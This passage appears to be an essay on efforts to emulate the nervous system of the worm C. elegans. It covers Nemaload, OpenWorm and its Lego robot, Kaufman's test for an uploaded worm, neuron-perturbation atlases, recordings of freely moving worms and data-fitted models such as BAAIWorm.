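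The last attraction is a plausible link to medicine. *C. elegans* is nobody's first choice for studying a human brain disease, and methods that rely on a transparent animal won't work through a skull. Dalrymple compared the worm to a Moon landing on the way to Alpha Centauri, since it would at least teach some of the right skills. He conceded that critics could call it climbing a tree to get to the Moon, and that this objection was hard to answer. He thought an ambitious postdoc might take on a project with one or two of these attractions, but a responsible supervisor would steer people away from a project with none.

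This is the most convincing part of his explanation, because it accounts for why no other funder or laboratory stepped in after Thiel. It also fits his own later move into AI safety research. Writing as davidad, he said he no longer felt compelled to work on the worm, though he wished more neuroscientists would.

Commenters on the retrospective, *Whole Brain Emulation*, disagreed about how strongly the project's failure suggests that emulation is hard. One asked whether Dalrymple had met some huge obstacle that a hundred people with millions of dollars couldn't overcome, or had just lacked the people and money. niconiconi answered that funding had been a major factor. Another commenter compared such projects to walking towards a point in the distance and finding a maze in the way. The walker has measured the distance correctly and added a safety margin, but learns about the walls only by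 running into them.

Nemaload's history doesn't show whether the obstacle was technical difficulty or a lack of interest and funding, because the project ended before the team had tried the hardest parts. It doesn't show that the machine was impossible in 2013, or that a million dollars would have paid for it. The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle, because difficulty is one reason academics and funders stay away, and if they stay away, nobody finds out how difficult the problem is. The answer doesn't affect how the forecast is judged, since Dalrymple's prediction that a simulation would exist wasn't conditional on his funding.

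The closest thing to a test is *Model of C. elegans nervous system*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Sixteen forecasters gave a 25% chance that, if a proposed research organisation gets its funding by 2025, someone will develop a model before 2031 that can predict what every neuron does when one is stimulated. This is only a guess by a small group.

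## OpenWorm, later worm models and the test for an uploaded worm

Ken Hayworth and Stephen Larson disagreed in 2011 about whether anyone should simulate the worm before researchers knew which of its synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory. Hayworth preferred to start with the retina, where researchers can tell a synapse's type from its appearance. He added in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* that synapse types in other tissue would become easier to identify by appearance once laboratories routinely combined electron microscopy with recordings from living neurons.

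Larson was content to leave the signs of the synapses blank for the time being. He thought laboratories were producing worm data with no common purpose, and that a simulation would show them which gaps to work on. He wrote that methods for reading the signs already existed, but that government agencies had little interest in paying to use them on worms.

Larson's plan won't produce a working worm if signals also travel by routes that the model leaves out, even with the right sign and weight for every connection it includes.

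### What OpenWorm built

On 1 January 2010, the software engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted that his New Year's resolution was to simulate the worm's brain. Larson, then a doctoral student in San Diego, took up the idea, and the OpenWorm project started a year later with volunteers. It raised $121,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in May 2014.

The project's 2014 paper, *OpenWorm*, describes a framework for building a family of worm models, not a single model. *The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015) gives one long-term goal as reproducing the behaviour of the wild-type (ordinary, unmutated) worm in a variety of surroundings. A model that did so would be a simulation of a typical worm, not an upload, so emulation was never quite the project's aim.

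*OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the two main programs the volunteers built. Sibernetic simulates the body as a mass of soft particles in fluid, and c302 generates the nervous system. *c302* (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018) explains that the program can produce networks at several levels of detail because nobody knew how detailed the neurons had to be.

According to its roadmap of February 2026, OpenWorm's current model has 302 identical neurons, with four types of ion channel based on measurements from muscle. The neurons drive 95 muscles in a body of about 100,000 particles. The body sends no signals back to the neurons, so the simulated worm can't retreat from a poke. The Hiroshima group's much simpler model could do this in 2005.

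The standard run simulates 15 milliseconds of the worm's life. A real worm crawling at 0.15 millimetres per second moves about two thousandths of a millimetre in that time, far less than one full bend of its body. The roadmap gives the model's speed, curvature and wave frequency as within 15% of a real worm's, but a 15-millisecond run is too short to support that comparison, and the roadmap lists the software for checking it automatically as broken. Longer runs are possible, and OpenWorm has released a film of five simulated seconds.

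The roadmap set targets of September 2026 for replacing the identical neurons with 128 distinct types and December 2026 for a worm that responds to touch. It lists both stages as waiting on basic repairs to the software. OpenWorm estimated that those repairs would take 133 hours, a little over three weeks for one full-time programmer, and had assigned nobody to them. Michael Skuhersky, the author of the Asterisk essay, blames OpenWorm's slow progress on a lack of data. The lack of data is surely the larger problem, but the project is plainly short of people too.

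OpenWorm also has little money. In May 2026 John White, who led the mapping of the worm's connectome, gave the project his share of the Wiley Prize in Biomedical Sciences. Larson (2026), in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm*, called it the largest single gift in the project's history. The money will pay for an update to an online anatomy browser and for students' travel to conferences.

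### The Lego robot and Kaufman's test

OpenWorm's best-known result came from Timothy Busbice, one of its founders. In late 2014 news sites reported that scientists had uploaded a worm into a Lego robot. According to Smithsonian magazine's *We've Put a Worm's Mind in a Lego Robot's Body*, Busbice connected a simulation of the connectome to a wheeled robot. A sonar sensor stood in for the worm's nose neurons, and the motor neurons on the left and right sides of the body controlled the robot's left and right motors. The robot stopped when something came close to the sonar sensor, and moved forward or back when someone triggered its touch sensors.

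Smithsonian magazine was impressed that nobody had programmed the robot with instructions, though somebody had chosen the connection weights. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, Kaufman noted that Busbice seemed to have set every connection to +1 or −1, and that it was unclear how he knew which sign to use for each. Kaufman's best guess was that the signs came from the Hiroshima model, whose creators had picked them because they worked.

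Two studies from 2026 give more reason to doubt what such a robot proves. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They fed the fly's sensory signals into the worm's neurons and trained an artificial neural network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, but they called the result biologically meaningless. In *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, Nichele (2026) left the worm's wiring fixed and trained only a small output layer on a set of test tasks. Randomly rewired networks of the same size often did better. The tasks were not ones a worm performs, and the results varied a lot with the set-up, so they are weak evidence about the worm, but they show that a trained layer can get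 good results from almost any wiring.

The same excitement returned in September 2026, when people used a new fruit fly connectome to make videos of a "fly" playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code and found that most of the demonstrations did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

Kaufman had two objections to calling the robot an upload. The first was that real worms can learn, for example, that a certain temperature means food, and then seek out that temperature. They do this without growing new neurons or connections, so he reasoned that their weights must change. Every existing simulation kept its weights fixed. His other objection was that the weights did not come from any individual worm, so no particular worm had been uploaded.

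He then proposed a test. Experimenters would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus one way and another group to respond the opposite way, then scan worms from both groups and simulate each one. He would count it as good progress if the simulated worms responded as their originals had. He also wanted to see the simulated worms learn in a similar way.

The two groups make this a good test. A model of a typical worm gives the same response for both groups, so it is right about only half of the animals. With ten worms in each group, someone who guessed each worm's training by flipping a coin would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. Kaufman did not say what the scan could include. If experimenters recorded a worm's response to the trained stimulus and fitted the model to the recording, the model could pass by reproducing it. A fair test would have to keep that stimulus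 out of the scan.

Worms can already be trained for such a test. In the 2021 LessWrong discussion, a commenter pointed to an experiment by Alcor, a cryonics organisation, in which worms trained to respond to a smell still remembered it after being frozen and revived.

Skuhersky, who took up work like Nemaload's as a doctoral student in Edward Boyden's laboratory, proposed a different standard in Asterisk in 2025. Under this standard, a good simulation should predict the future activity of a real nervous system that starts in the same state, respond to a poke or a flash of light as the real worm would, and not build up errors over time.

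Skuhersky's standard is broader than Kaufman's test, which a model could pass by getting one learned response right and everything else wrong. But a model of a typical worm might do well by Skuhersky's standard if all the real worms had led similar lives, so only Kaufman's test requires a model to reproduce something specific to an individual worm. Skuhersky's standard is also hard to apply literally. Real neurons don't respond the same way every time, so even a perfect copy would diverge from its original, and it would be fairer to compare the range of things each does.

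As of December 2026, no worm model has passed Kaufman's test or met Skuhersky's standard. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that an emulation needs at least wiring, accurate neural activity, hormones and similar influences, and change through experience, and that no existing model of any brain has all of them.

### Exciting neurons one at a time

The experiment closest to Dalrymple's plan came from the Princeton laboratory of Andrew Leifer, who had steered worms with lasers as a graduate student. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms whose neurons both respond to light and glow when active. They held each worm still under a microscope and excited one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes, while recording the others. Their system picked most of its targets at random, whereas Dalrymple's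 machine was meant to choose each experiment based on the last.

They combined data from 113 worms and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, or 6%, exciting one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Of these effects, 11% were inhibitory. The criteria were strict, and many of the remaining pairs were left undecided rather than shown to be unconnected.

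Randi and colleagues then checked whether the wiring could predict these results. They built a model with weights from the connectome, signs estimated from the genes each neuron uses, and standard assumptions about timing. Neuron pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one, but over all pairs the model did worse than predicting the average response every time. They next chose the signs and weights that best fitted the measurements, without adding new connections, and the fit improved but was still poor.

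This is partly because neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing chemicals called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers excited it. In 18 mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, the responses the researchers examined most closely shrank or disappeared. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides, often within seconds.

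This counts against the 2011 version of Larson's argument, because the wiring diagram had no blanks for these signals, and filling in its existing blanks as well as possible was not enough. It also counts against Hayworth's hope of reading from structure whether a connection excites or inhibits. The neuron AFD has the molecular equipment to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but excites it because a neuropeptide outweighs the inhibition. Larson can fairly answer that a framework can be extended. OpenWorm plans to add 31,479 possible neuropeptide links to its model and compare the model with the Princeton measurements before going further.

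The atlas has limits as a basis for emulation. It records the total effect of one neuron on another through all routes, so it doesn't give the weight of any single synapse. The engineered worms were also sluggish, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second when free to move.

It also does not describe any one worm. Exciting each of the 188 neurons in the head once, at one every 30 seconds, would take 94 minutes, more than twice as long as the longest recordings. Randi and colleagues also want future experiments to excite several neurons together. At that rate, exciting every pair in the head once would take six days.

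### Recording worms as they move

Researchers can't learn how a worm's neurons produce behaviour by recording from a worm that is held still. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a microscope the team built to follow a crawling worm and keep its head in view. In the first set of recordings, 14 worms explored a patch of sparse food for 16 minutes each. The team recorded about 143 neurons per worm, along with its speed, posture, head movements and feeding. They later extended the work to more than 60 worms and identified the neurons by name in 40 of the recordings.

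They fitted an equation to each neuron that predicts its activity from what the worm is doing:

activity = R/(s + 1) × (a × velocity + b × head bend + c × feeding) + s/(s + 1) × (previous activity − baseline) + baseline

The numbers a, b and c give how strongly the neuron's activity follows each behaviour. R takes one value when the worm moves forward and another when it reverses. The number s sets how much the past matters. At s = 0 the neuron's activity depends only on present behaviour, and at s = 9 the neuron keeps nine tenths of its previous distance from the baseline at each step. About 83 of the 143 neurons followed at least one behaviour. When the researchers tried to explain one worm's neurons with another worm's behaviour, the model fitted under 3% of them.

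The activity and behaviour in this study are measured, and the numbers in the equation are fitted. But the equation calculates neural activity from behaviour, and an emulation would need to do the reverse. No neuron in the equation affects any other, and it needs the worm's behaviour as an input, so it can't run without data from a real worm. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) instead predicts a worm's movements from its neural activity. This model also leaves out the neurons' direct effects on one another, because each recording covers only some of the neurons.

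The worms that Atanas and colleagues engineered could still learn normally. This may be the most useful detail for Kaufman's test, because experimenters could train two groups of the worms and record both.

They would still miss much of the nervous system. Schons estimates that the best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with 143 out of 302 (47%), unless it counts only neurons that researchers could identify. Either way, the recordings by Atanas and colleagues cover only the head.

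### Models fitted to recordings

The most complete attempt to join brain and body since OpenWorm is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's group published in Nature Computational Science on 16 December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. Its neurons have realistic shapes and are wired according to the connectome. They move a soft body through a three-dimensional world and receive sensory feedback from it. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as real worms do.

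The shapes and wiring come from measurements, but Ma's group had to fit the weights. As OpenWorm describes the method, the group started with a guess and repeatedly adjusted each weight to bring the model's activity closer to recordings of real worms. This is an advance on the Hiroshima group, which fitted its weights to the behaviour it wanted to see. Different sets of weights may still match the same recordings equally well. BAAIWorm includes only 136 of the 302 neurons, and *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the whole nervous system.

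Other groups have tried to reproduce perturbation experiments in software. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* describes a model fitted to whole-brain recordings. Its developers started the model from a stretch of a real worm's activity, switched on one neuron and simulated what the others did next. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a core group of neurons that control crawling, and compares the simulated effects of exciting each neuron to the Princeton measurements. Both models are closer to Skuhersky's standard than a robot that stops at walls, because they make predictions about particular neurons.

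Researchers can skip the biology and train a general-purpose neural network to continue a recording of neural activity. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes networks that were trained on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. Extrapolating from how accuracy improved with more data, it estimates that robust long-range prediction would require recordings from about 8,400 worms, thirty times as many. These networks have no senses and no body, so even with that much data they would meet only part of Skuhersky's standard.

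### Several kinds of data from the same worm

By late 2025 researchers had separate maps of the worm's wiring, its gene activity and the effects of its neurons on one another. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) argued that researchers could not combine these into a working model, because the datasets were too small and came from different worms. If a neuron responds strongly in one animal and has a large synapse in another, nobody can tell whether the synapse caused the response.

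They proposed exciting a living worm's neurons and recording the responses, then preserving the same worm and mapping its connections and many of its molecules. The mapping would use expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that an ordinary microscope can see finer detail. After doing this with many worms, researchers could work out how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine what it does. They would test the resulting model by removing an ion channel from it and checking its predictions against real worms that lack the same channel.

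A collaboration between Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google has partly done this in a larger animal. Schons reports that the team recorded 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva and then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. The work had cost more than $10 million since 2019, and people were still correcting the wiring map in early 2026.

Such data would make Kaufman's test much more realistic. If researchers learned from many worms how visible structure relates to function, they could in principle scan a trained worm and work out its particular weights. This would work only if learning leaves traces that the microscope can see, which nobody has shown for a whole worm. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals rather than represent any one of them. Such an emulation might satisfy Skuhersky, but it would respond the same way for both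 of Kaufman's groups of worms.
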